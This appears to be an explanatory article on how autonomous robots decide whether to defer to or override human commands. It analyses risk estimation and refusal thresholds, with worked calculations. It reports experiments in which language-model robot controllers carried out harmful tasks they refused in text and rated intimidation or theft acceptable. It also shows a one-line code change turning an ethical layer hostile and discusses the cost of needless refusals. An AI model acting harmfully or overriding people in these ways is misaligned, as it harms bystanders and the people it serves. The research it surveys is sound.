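# How autonomous robots decide when to override a human and when to defer

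## The choice a robot faces when a command may cause harm

Robots that share space with people take orders from them. A household assistant fetches things, and a driverless taxi goes where its passenger wants. Nearly all of these orders are harmless, but occasionally one is not, because the person has missed a hazard, has seen it and judged it acceptable, or, rarely, means harm. The person's decision then conflicts with the one the robot's own estimate favours, and the robot can carry out only one action. It defers if it follows the person's decision against its own estimate, and it overrides the person if it replaces their decision with its own. Arbitration is the rule that turns a human command and a robot's own proposal into a single action. Researchers study it in human-robot interaction, control engineering and machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral constraints into machines.

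Suppose a person tells a household robot to carry a pan of boiling oil from the stove to the table while a small child is sitting on the floor beside the route. This case expands a one-line example in *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), which introduces a simulated test bed for robots that refuse commands. The robot could comply, refuse with or without a reason, or set off and stop if the child moves. It could also ask whether the person knows the child is there, or propose an alternative, such as letting the oil cool or going round the other side of the table. Or it could hand over control by leaving the pan to the person or calling in a remote operator.

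Kuzmenko and Shvai give their simulated robot seven actions: compliance, four kinds of refusal ranging from a plain no to a no with a safer suggestion, a clarifying question, and a separate counter-proposal. The robot can't stop halfway or hand over control, because it makes only one decision per command. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which matches the abilities that robots need with the benchmarks that test them, also treats these options separately. It counts choosing among execution, verification, assistance and refusal as one ability, and cancelling a command, stopping or transferring control as another. The split makes sense because a robot can easily refuse while the pan of oil is still on the stove, but once the oil is beside the child, it mostly has to decide how to stop or who should take over.

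A robot's clarifying questions are limited by what it knows about its surroundings. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), a robot refuses an order to destroy a mug because destroying things is forbidden, and it asks what the person means when an order is ambiguous. It may still misunderstand if it sees two vases and the person means a third, hidden one. Similarly, a kitchen robot that has not noticed a child nearby has no reason to ask whether a command could hurt the child.

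A robot can also create risk by stopping or refusing a command. According to Google's July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, its new model for supervising robots halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. That is about right for a robot carrying laundry, but one that stops beside the child while holding the pan keeps boiling oil within the child's reach for as long as the child stays there. Stopping can also spill the oil, because liquid keeps moving when the pan stops and an arm that loses motor power may sag. If the robot refuses the command while the pan is on a burner that is still on, the oil keeps heating. This reasoning rests on the physics of the case, not on accident records. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) make a corresponding point about medicine, that withholding an autonomous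 diagnostic system from a remote region with too few caregivers can also do harm.

### Who overrides whom

People use the word "override" for at least three different events, and the boiling oil can produce any of them.

The robot overrides the human when it leaves the pan on the stove against orders. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses a robot guide dog whose blind owner orders it to go at a green light while a driver is running the red. The dog should stay put. A robot can also override a human without a spoken command. If it catches the wrist of an adult who is about to swing the pan over the child's head, it replaces the adult's decision with its own.

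Handing a decision to the human means passing on a choice that the robot cannot make with confidence, so neither one's decision replaces the other's. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that Google DeepMind (2026) introduced in July, tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model in charge of a robot requests human intervention when it is uncertain.

A person overrides the robot by hitting the emergency stop, pulling the arm away or forcing a command through. The robot and the human can also override each other in the same episode. In another case from Slavkovik and colleagues, a passenger who needs to get to hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi overrides the passenger by refusing, and the passenger then overrides the taxi by forcing it to turn.

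Remote operation also makes it harder to tell what counts as an override. 1X, a robotics company, sells a humanoid home robot called NEO, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that its owners can schedule chore sessions in which a 1X employee operates the robot from the company's headquarters in California. Control passes from the robot to a person, but neither has overridden the other, because there was no disagreement, and the robot did not decide to hand over control. The distinction matters when counting human takeovers, because a high number can come from a cautious robot that hands over control whenever it is in doubt or from a reckless one that people keep having to stop.

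### Where the choice sits in the control loop

A robot acts by repeating a cycle. Its sensors deliver camera images, distances and joint positions. A prediction step estimates what will happen next, such as where the child will be in two seconds or how far the oil will tilt. A planner then proposes an action, such as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the left, and a check approves, changes or blocks it before anything reaches the motors. The arbitration component sits at this check, where it can compare the person's command with the robot's proposal. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's first ethical governor, designed to block impermissible actions by armed military robots, sat at the same point in the cycle.

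A robot's software can check how it moves without checking whether it should act. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a low-cost robot arm, in a widely used software harness. On every call, the model receives two camera images, the joint positions and the instruction, and returns either one movement or a report that it has finished or given up. Approvers, small programs between the model and the motors, then limit movements that are too fast or out of bounds. No step checks whether the robot should follow the instruction at all. In the boiling-oil case, such approvers would slow the robot down but still let it carry the pan past the child.

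Grover gave the arm three harmful household tasks, five times each: put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, and loose vitamin tablets in the kids' snack bowl. The model attempted all 15 and completed four. The others failed because the arm was clumsy, and none of the model's reports of giving up mentioned the hazard. Grover then showed the same model the camera frames from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. The evidence for this extra check is thin. It never ran while the robot was operating, the instructions named the hazardous item and where it would end up, and with 15 trials the true catch rate could be as low as 80%.

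A larger experiment by Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, supports the same conclusion. They gave seven current models five dangerous tasks, first as text requests and then with the models controlling a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18–25% when they controlled the robot in simulation. On the physical robot, the six models that commanded the position of its grippers refused 18% of 612 trials, while three models that commanded joint angles refused 41% of 252. Each task had a single wording, so the exact rates are weak evidence, but the drop is large and occurred both in simulation and on the physical robot.

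The transcripts are more useful than the totals because they show that the failures occur at different points of the loop. Some are failures of sensing, as when a model told to stab a baby doll never recognised it as a doll. Others are failures of prediction. In 174 runs where a model agreed to put a can of compressed air on a burner, none of the transcripts mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. In three other attempts, a model identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway, so the failure was in the decision itself. A better safety check would not help a robot that mistook the doll for a bag of food. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started moving, so these models would probably give little protection to a child who crawls into the robot's path after it has taken a pan off the stove.

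A person can be either in this loop or on it. A human in the loop gives input at every step, for instance by steering the arm with a joystick or approving each movement, and the robot does not proceed without that input. A human on the loop supervises while the robot runs by itself, and can intervene. Someone who orders the robot to carry the oil and then watches it is on the loop. Someone who gives the order and leaves the room is neither in nor on the loop, and neither is a supervisor who looks up too late to intervene. The person's position affects arbitration because a robot with a human in the loop has a new command to weigh against its own proposal at every cycle, while a robot with a human on the loop has only the original command, followed by silence that could mean approval or inattention.

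### Ethical risk and physical risk

The physical risk in the kitchen is the chance that the oil spills on someone and how badly it would burn them. Ethical risk is the estimated probability and severity of a morally relevant harm, which includes injury as well as harms such as the loss of autonomy or privacy.

Even when the harm is an ordinary injury, a physical estimate leaves out facts that matter. Menon and Alexander emphasize who bears the risk and whether they consented to it. They imagine an autonomous car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. The car reduces total harm but shifts a disproportionate share of the remaining harm onto small pedestrians, and someone has to justify that shift. Both facts also matter in the oil example. If the adult who gave the order were the only person near the route,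 they would have chosen to take the 2% risk of a spill, whereas a child there would bear the same risk without having chosen it. Slavkovik and colleagues similarly distinguish a machine's user, who can accept a danger to themselves, from nearby workers, who cannot consent in the same way.

Some ethical risks involve no injury. A force sensor would not detect a robot photographing someone without consent, for example. Lindahl (2025) reports for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute that, in tests of language models as robot controllers, multiple models rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, take nonconsensual photographs in a shower and steal credit card information.

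The hardest cases are those where avoiding one moral harm causes another. Suppose a robot reminds a patient at home to take a medicine, and the patient refuses. Pressing the matter might protect their wellbeing, but letting it go would respect their autonomy, at least if they understand what they are refusing. They may have a good reason, such as a side effect that the robot doesn't know about. The robot could remind them again later, tell a nurse, which would reduce the patient's privacy, or trick them into taking it. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), the prompt for Clara, a conversational robot, includes dilemmas for it to raise with people. One is whether it would be all right to manipulate a person into taking their medicine for their own good. Another is whether to disobey an order not to intervene when someone is about to harm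 themselves.

Slavkovik and colleagues describe a domestic version, in which a robot refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. In the pill and beer cases, the person whose wishes are at stake is also the person who may be harmed. In the oil case, the adult wants the pan moved but someone else could be burned, and most people will find that conflict easy to settle. A robot that combines all harm into one score will treat the patient and the child alike, and it arguably shouldn't.

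### Two ways to be wrong

An arbitration rule can fail by letting a harmful action through, which is a miss, or by blocking a harmless one, which is a needless refusal. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. Artificial Corner's newsletter article *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* reports second-hand that 1X built its NEO robot not to pick up anything heavy, hot or sharp. That rule stops a robot from carrying boiling oil past a child, but also from carrying a hot pan across an empty kitchen. A robot that always obeys makes no needless refusals but lets every harmful command through.

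The two errors are rarely equally serious. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a proposed decision gate for robots that take instructions through a language model, assigns a penalty to each outcome. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear and harmless one. Asking a question carries a penalty of 1 if the instruction was harmless and 2 if it was unsafe, because a person who insists may still talk the robot into it. Refusing an unsafe instruction or executing a harmless one carries no penalty. Suppose the robot estimates a 10% chance that carrying the oil is unsafe and a 90% chance that the command is clear and harmless. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for complying, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. At a 3% chance that the command is unsafe it would comply, and at 70% it would refuse. Derner acknowledges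 that these numbers reflect a preference. An operator who valued a child's safety more highly could raise the 20, and the robot would then ask in some cases where it now complies. It would not refuse more often, because the choice between asking and refusing depends only on the other penalties, which favor refusing once the chance that the command is unsafe passes 60%.

Designs fall into three families. Under a threshold rule, the robot refuses or intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds a set cut-off, such as a 5% chance of spilling oil on a person. An adaptive rule adjusts the cut-off, or the strength of the intervention, to experience, context or the person. For example, the robot might become more cautious in a home where children often run through the kitchen. In probabilistic arbitration, the family that includes Derner's gate, the robot weighs possible actions using its beliefs about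 what the person wants, how dangerous the situation is and how reliable its own estimates are. All three approaches require the robot to estimate the risk first, and a camera image of a child and a pan does not directly provide that estimate.

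## Estimating ethical risk before acting

Researchers have given robots three ways to estimate ethical risk before acting. The robot can simulate the consequences of each available action, run the command through a classifier trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, or combine its own measurements with scores from human experts. Each method produces a number, but only the classifier's starts out as a probability, so similar scores from different methods can mean different things.

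### Simulating the consequences

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine, a simulator that models the robot and its surroundings. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It simulates each candidate action, records what happens to the robot and to any person nearby, scores the danger of each outcome, and steers the controller towards the action with the best score.

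Their example has a robot and a person both approaching a hole in the ground. An outcome scores 0 if it is safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole, the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
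| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes whichever action leaves her in the least danger. Only moving ahead and to the right brings her score below 10, so the robot bumps into her. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, point out that the collision breaks the robot's normal rules but is more ethical because it avoids the greater harm. The robot overrides the human without any spoken command, as it would by catching the adult's wrist in the kitchen. The rule also puts the person's safety absolutely above the robot's, so the robot would drive into the hole itself to lower her danger by a single point.

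Winfield and colleagues tested the idea on e-pucks, simple mobile robots, with a second e-puck standing in for the person. The hole was virtual, a 60 cm square that only the first robot could detect, and a motion-tracking system supplied both robots' positions. Every half second, a laptop could simulate about 30 actions, each ten seconds ahead, so the robot chose among 30 points on a grid around the hole and its goal. On its own, the first robot avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot drove straight at the hole, the first left its route and headed it off, again in every run.

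That record is weak evidence about people. The proxy ran a simple program that drove it forward and made it swerve away from obstacles, and the rescue depended on the swerve. A person might stop, step round the robot or trip over it. The proxy was also slow, covering only 0.7 metres in the engine's ten-second prediction window. Someone walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second covers that distance in half a second, between one run of the engine and the next.

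The team then added a second proxy, so that two "people" headed for the hole at once. Winfield reports in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that in 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times (42%). It had enough time to save one, but the videos showed it starting towards one proxy, noticing the other almost immediately and turning round, until it was too late to save either. The engine recalculated twice a second and nothing committed the robot to its previous choice, so it could keep switching between two equal dangers. Many of the successes came from luck, when small differences in the robots' starting positions and times made the engine detect one danger first.

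The engine had recognised both dangers in these runs, but the failure came in choosing between them. The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on one. That seems too cautious, because a robot that stuck with the first proxy it moved towards would not need to rank one life above another, and it would probably have saved at least one proxy in most runs.

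A subtler problem is that the danger scores measure severity but not probability. The engine treats the simulated outcome of an action as certain, so a person walking towards the hole gets a 10 whether she is bound to fall in or will probably notice it. If she has probability p of falling in, her expected danger is 10p if the robot stands still and 4 if it bumps into her. A robot that minimised her expected danger would therefore collide with her only if p were above 40%. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) proposes a general version of this calculation, in which a machine assigns probabilities to the relevant facts and to the moral priorities that apply given those facts, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. However, the formula takes the probabilities as given, and obtaining them is most of the difficulty for a robot watching a person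 walk.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the method to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, and called it an ethical layer. The layer contains models of the robot's controller, the world and the human, so it can check both goals, such as delivering a package, and single arm movements. Engineers can inspect and verify the layer on its own because it is separate from the rest of the software. In four experiments, a second NAO again played the human and could give the first robot a spoken order to go to one of two places. The experimenters could designate either place as dangerous. The layer kept the second robot from harm in these simple scenarios.

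Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the human to be the hardest part to build, but they argue that it only has to be as complex as the robot and its job require. They mention RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the body to estimate how comfortable a person is while it lifts them from a bed. Their argument is convincing for a robot that only lifts people. A household robot that fetches, cooks and reminds people about pills needs a much broader model, and the experiments with proxies give little idea of how well such a model would work.

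### The same forecasts with a different score

The layer's scoring step determines how its forecasts are used, and a small change to that step can turn the robot against people. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) staged a version of the shell game, a swindle in which players guess which cup hides a ball. They used two buttons on the floor and two NAO robots, one acting as an assistant and the other as a proxy for a human. Only the assistant has information about which button is correct. It has five candidate actions: walking to either button, pointing at either button, or doing nothing. About once a second, it uses the proxy's direction of movement to infer which button the proxy is approaching, then predicts where both robots will end up under each action. In these predictions, the proxy always goes where the assistant points.

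A formula turns each predicted position into a desirability between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores almost 1. The layer imposes the best of the five actions only if it scores more than 0.2 above the worst, so it doesn't intervene when the robot's choice makes little difference. The ethical version of the robot uses only the human's q. It waves its arms to point out the right button if she heads for the wrong one, and leaves her alone if she is already heading for the right one.

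Changing one line of code makes the robot competitive or aggressive. With its own q in place of the human's, the competitive robot goes to the correct button itself and blocks her if she is heading there. With a minus sign in front of the human's q, the aggressive robot points her to the wrong button when she has chosen correctly and does nothing when she is making a mistake. The prediction code is the same in all three versions, so better forecasts would only make the aggressive robot more effective.

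Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They acknowledge that attackers can also hack a car that has no ethical layer, but argue that turning it into a weapon is much harder when its behaviour doesn't depend on a few explicit rules. One defence they consider is for the robot to check its rules with a secure server and run without them if the check fails. That would disable a corrupted layer, but a robot without the layer would also let the person walk into the hole. The experiment supports protecting the scoring code more than it supports leaving it out, because it shows how much changing one line can alter the robot's behaviour but doesn't compare the harm from tampering with the harm that a working layer prevents.

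### Classifying the command

Simulation needs a model of everything that might cause harm. A classifier avoids this by learning from labelled examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the design combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network reads a description of the robot's task and assigns one probability to "unsafe" and one to "acceptable". The governor turns these into a risk score R:

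R = 0.6 p(unsafe) + 0.2 (1 − max p) + 0.2 Var(p)

The second term is meant to measure the network's uncertainty, and the third is meant to measure the spread of its probabilities. If R is below a cut-off, the robot carries out the task. Otherwise the governor overrides the command and moves the arm to a safe pose.

The two extra terms add no information. With only two classes, the probabilities must add up to 1, so if p is the probability of "unsafe", the other is 1 − p, and p determines everything in the formula. The second term contains 1 − max p, which is just the smaller of p and 1 − p. The variance depends on the convention, but the scores in the paper go up to about 0.67, which is possible only with the sample variance, 2(p − ½)². Substituting both gives:

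R = 0.1 + 0.4p + 0.4p² when p is at most ½

R = 0.3 + 0.4p² when p is at least ½

Both expressions rise with p and meet at R = 0.4, so any cut-off on R is equivalent to a cut-off on p. For example, stopping the robot at R = 0.5 is the same as stopping it when p reaches about 0.71. R also rises with p throughout under the other common definition of variance. Changes in the variance and uncertainty terms nearly cancel, because the uncertainty term is largest at p = ½, where the variance is zero. Together the two terms add between 0.075 and 0.1 for any command, so R is approximately 0.6p plus a constant.

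The governor can therefore be only as good as its classifier, which Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested on 2,782 descriptions that they had held back from training. The classifier was right about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for a program that calls everything acceptable. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe descriptions (33%) and flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). A conservative safety filter, which is how the paper presents the governor, would have the higher error rate on acceptable descriptions, because it would flag many harmless commands in order to miss very few harmful ones.

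These figures also come from sentences about right and wrong in general. The robot trials used simulated task descriptions, and the paper reports no error rates for them. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut say the governor judges the intent of a task and leaves hazard sensing to other controllers. They list camera input and tests on physical robots as future work.

### Confident and calibrated estimates

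A probability estimate is confident if it is near 0 or 1. A robot's estimates are calibrated if they match how often outcomes occur, so that about 5% of the commands rated as having a 5% chance of being unsafe are unsafe. Estimates can have either property without the other. For example, 46% of the descriptions in the earlier test were unsafe, so a classifier that assigned every description a 46% chance of being unsafe would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not help a robot choose between two commands.

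The governor's risk scores cluster around 0.10–0.15 and 0.65–0.70, which by the formula above correspond to confident estimates, with p below about 0.11 or above about 0.93. But of the 1,592 test descriptions that the classifier passed as acceptable, 419 (26%) were unsafe. If most of those 1,592 had scores in the lower cluster, the classifier was estimating a risk of at most about 11% for a group in which the actual rate was more than twice that.

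The validation loss, the average penalty for wrong probabilities on the held-back descriptions, supports the same conclusion. For each description, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it becomes very large when the model is confident and wrong. A model that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.69. During training, the classifier's loss on its training examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its validation loss rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. By the end, its probabilities for new descriptions were worse than always answering 50%, even though it could still pick the right label fairly often. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut attribute the rise to overfitting, meaning that the model memorised its training examples, but they also call it consistent with the governor's conservative purpose. The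 rise is not evidence of caution, because the model was overconfident in both directions.

Poor calibration matters most when a robot compares the expected penalties of its options. Derner's decision gate complies with a command if it estimates the chance of harm at 3%. If the real chance for such commands were 26%, the expected penalty would be 5.2 for complying and 1.26 for asking, so the robot should have asked. Engineers could correct this mistake by rescaling the classifier's probabilities to match the observed frequencies. Rescaling doesn't change how commands rank by risk, though, so it could not reduce the misses without adding needless refusals.

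### Scoring by expert judgement

A physics simulator can't predict whether a patient will lose trust in her robot, and large sets of labelled examples may not exist for a new kind of care. *ff4ERA* (2025), a framework from the universities of Bari and L'Aquila, relies on expert judgement instead. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "her temperature is high" can be partly true. It scores each type of harm separately by multiplying the level of risk, the certainty of that level, and the importance of the harm.

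The framework's worked example is a version of the pill dilemma, with three possible harms to the patient: physical harm, violation of her autonomy and loss of trust. For physical harm, the robot has ratings from 1 to 10 for the severity of her condition (8), her blood pressure (7), her temperature (9) and her mental state (6). A temperature rating starts to count as high at 6 and is fully high at 10, so a 9 is high to the degree (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. Similar calculations give 0.6 for severity and 0.25 for blood pressure. Under one rule, physical harm is high if any of these three is high, and the rule takes the largest value, 0.75. The framework then combines all the rules that apply and averages the result to get a risk level of 78%.

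The certainty and the weight come from experts. In the example, the degree of belief that the temperature is high is 0.79 and the confidence in the rule is 0.8, which multiply to a certainty of 0.632. For the weights, an expert compares the harms in pairs. Physical harm is rated three times as important as autonomy and five times as important as trust, and autonomy three times as important as trust, which gives weights of 0.573, 0.282 and 0.145. The scores are then:

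- Physical harm: 78 × 0.632 × 0.573 = 28.25
- Violation of autonomy: 25 × 0.648 × 0.282 = 4.57
- Loss of trust: 65 × 0.525 × 0.145 = 4.95

The paper concludes that reducing physical harm should be the robot's first priority.

A nurse who disagreed with this result could find the number she disputed, which is an advantage over a neural network. Mistakes are also easier to find. For example, the paper reports a consistency ratio of 0.69 for its pairwise comparisons, which fails the standard limit of 0.10, but this is an arithmetic error and the correct ratio is about 0.03. The evidence behind the numbers is a bigger weakness, because the weights come from a single expert, assumed for simplicity, and the case is an illustration with no real patient. These judgements matter because, in the paper's sensitivity analysis, the certainty and the weight each affect the physical-harm score more than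 any one of the patient's ratings does.

The framework's handling of uncertainty is more worrying. It multiplies each risk by its certainty, so a less certain risk appears lower. If a faulty thermometer and a doubtful rule reduced the certainty for physical harm to 0.1, its score would fall to 78 × 0.1 × 0.573 = 4.47. Physical harm would drop from the highest-ranked risk to the lowest, although the patient was just as ill. A cautious design would keep the risk level separate from its certainty, so that a high risk with low certainty could prompt the robot to measure again or call a nurse.

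The fuzzy rules can also rank risks in the wrong order. As the patient's illness worsens from low to medium severity and nothing else changes, the physical-harm score first falls, because a rule for medium harm starts to apply and pulls the average down. The paper suggests ways to adjust the rules to remove this dip, but still lists as a confirmed result that more severe illness always raises the score. Another rule sets the violation of autonomy to low if the patient's competence is low or her refusal is unclear. A competent patient's refusal could therefore count for less if she has trouble speaking after a stroke.

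### What each method cannot see

The boiling oil example shows what each method can miss. A consequence engine could compare routes past the child very well if its model included the child, the pan and the way oil moves. But Winfield and colleagues programmed the world into their simulator in advance, and their robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings. If the model left out the child, every route would look safe.

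Simulation also has trouble with moral facts that aren't outcomes, such as an adult's consent to the risk of a spill or a patient's right to refuse a pill. Simulating the burn or the missed dose more accurately would not reveal either of them. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, a later post on the same engine, points out that a robot can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to work out how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

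A text classifier is better suited to detecting such facts, because people often write about consent and refusal. But it processes only text, so "Carry the pan of oil to the table" gets the same score whether the kitchen floor is empty or a child is sitting on it, unless someone mentions the child. The governor also scores only the command, not its own response. Moving to a safe pose could be dangerous if the arm is already holding the pan, and the score wouldn't reflect that. A consequence engine could at least simulate the safe pose as one more action.

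*ff4ERA* can include consent, competence and any other factor its designers list, but it leaves out anything they didn't think of. Its physical-harm score for the refused pill has no input for the medicine itself, so it would be 28.25 whether the patient was refusing a heart drug or a vitamin. The score reflects how ill she is, but the robot needs to know how much the pill would help her before it insists.

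## Fixed thresholds for refusing or intervening

Besides estimating risk, a robot needs a way to decide how much risk justifies refusing. With a threshold rule, designers set a single cut-off in advance. Such rules are fast and easy to inspect. Cars and aircraft have used them for years with the public on board, so there is evidence of how they fail.

### Deriving the cut-off from costs

A cut-off of 0.5 seems natural, because the robot then refuses whatever is more likely than not to cause harm. But it is right only if the two possible errors are equally costly. Let H be the cost of complying when harm follows, R the cost of a needless refusal, and p the probability that the command causes harm. Complying has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Refusing is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)R, which rearranges to:

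p > R / (H + R)

If H is 100 and R is 10, the cut-off is 10/110, or about 0.09. With these values, a robot that waited for 0.5 would carry the boiling oil past the child at a 40% risk of a burn, accepting an expected harm of 40 to avoid an expected loss of 6 from refusing needlessly. The neuro-symbolic governor stops its arm at a probability of about 0.71, which by the same formula makes sense only if a needless refusal is about 2.4 times as bad as the harm.

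A low cut-off means that most borderline refusals will be needless. Of eleven commands at the 0.09 cut-off, one on average would cause harm. Refusing all eleven prevents one harm, weighted at 100, but causes ten needless refusals, weighted at 10 each, so the robot breaks even. An owner whose robot has refused ten times for no visible reason may switch the check off and lose its protection. R should include that risk, and a designer who counts only the minute lost to each refusal will set R too low.

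The risk at which a robot should refuse also depends on what it is carrying. Suppose designers assign a penalty of 1,000 to a burn, 5 to a juice stain, and 10 to a needless refusal. The right cut-off is then about 0.01 for hot oil and 0.67 for juice. A robot that used a cut-off of 0.09 for both would carry the oil at an 8% risk of burning a child and refuse to carry the juice at a 10% risk of staining a carpet. Designers can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each kind of harm, or by comparing expected penalties directly.

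The formula so far applies when refusing a dangerous command prevents all the harm, which is roughly true while the pan is still on the stove. If refusing or stopping still leaves some harm, S, the cut-off becomes R / (H − S + R). With H at 100 and R at 10, an S of 50 raises the cut-off from 0.09 to 0.17. As S approaches H, the cut-off approaches 1, because stopping then does as much harm as carrying on. A robot already beside the child with a full pan should therefore use a higher cut-off for stopping than it used when deciding whether to set off, which a rule with one fixed number doesn't allow.

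Letting the robot ask a question also changes the calculation. If the robot could only comply or refuse, Derner's penalties of 20 and 4 for the two errors would give a single cut-off of 17%. When it can also ask, it starts asking at about 5% and refuses only above 60%.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor of 2009 is the historical model for robots that check their own actions against preset rules. Its rules come from the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement. It is named after the mechanical governor that kept steam engines within safe limits.

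The governor permits lethal force only while the robot has authority to use it. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through five steps:

1. **Certainty.** The robot's perception system puts each possible target in a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a certainty to that label. The governor compares the certainty with a threshold set before the mission. If it is too low, the robot may not attack, but it can manoeuvre to get a better look.
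2. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks every rule that forbids an attack, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. A single violation is enough to block the attack.
3. **Obligations.** The absence of a prohibition is not sufficient. At least one rule, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, must also require the attack, or the robot holds fire.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that does the least collateral damage. It then compares the damage with a limit that depends on the military importance of the target. On a five-point scale, the least important targets justify no collateral damage and the most important justify a high level. If the damage is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon.
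5. **Suppression.** If the attack fails any of these tests, the governor blocks it and reports the rule responsible, so that the robot or its commander can replan. A human operator can still override the governor.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. It identifies them with enough certainty to attack, but the governor suppresses the attack because the cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, the aircraft finds a convoy close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The limit for that target allows some collateral damage, so the governor chooses a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and damage limits were hypothetical. These scenarios show that the logic runs as intended, but they don't provide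 an error rate.

The design assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately and correctly estimate its own certainty, even in the confusion of battle. Arkin's team called this a major assumption, and the rest of the governor depends on it. Once the certainty exceeds the threshold, the governor records the target's identity as fact. If the threshold were 0.9, every later step would treat a target identified with a certainty of 0.91 the same as one at 0.999, although the first is 90 times more likely to be misidentified.

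Missing information can prevent an attack or allow one, depending on the step at which it is missing. An armed robot holds fire if its sensors cannot identify the target, but the attack can go ahead if its map leaves out a hospital, because no prohibition then applies. Similarly, a kitchen robot's rule about children has no effect until its camera detects the child.

### What noise does to a cut-off

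A fixed threshold fails more often as the robot's perception becomes less reliable. Suppose a robot refuses any command whose risk it estimates to be above 0.5, and it receives a command with a true risk of 0.7. Its estimate equals the true risk plus a random error, which follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The robot obeys the command if the error pulls the estimate below 0.5. The probability of this is Φ((0.5 − 0.7)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is 16% when σ is 0.2 and 37% when σ is 0.6.

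The table adds a nearly harmless command, with a true risk of 0.02, and the cut-off of 0.09 derived from costs:

| Cut-off | σ | Dangerous command passes | Nearly harmless command refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 37% | 21% |
| 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 36% |
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 15% | 45% |

Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but causes more needless refusals, while more noise increases both. Some of these Gaussian estimates fall below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability, but trimming them to that range would not move any across the cut-off.

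The cost-derived cut-off of 0.09 applies to the actual probability of harm, not to a noisy reading of it. In the bottom half of the table, the robot applies the cut-off directly to its readings and refuses a third of its nearly harmless commands, which nobody would tolerate. Suppose that one command in 100 has a true risk of 0.7 and the rest have a risk of 0.02. When σ is 0.2, a reading of 0.5 is about 11 times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a nearly harmless one. But nearly harmless commands are 99 times as common, so the chance that this command is dangerous is only about 10%. The probability of harm is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.09, so the robot in that household should start refusing at a reading of around 0.5.

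When σ is 0.6, the same reading of 0.5 implies a risk of only 3%, and even a reading of 1 implies 4%. No reading would justify a refusal, so the robot should look again or ask. To set a cut-off on a robot's readings, designers therefore need to know how noisy the readings are and how common dangerous commands are, as well as how bad each kind of mistake would be. The first two can differ from one home to the next.

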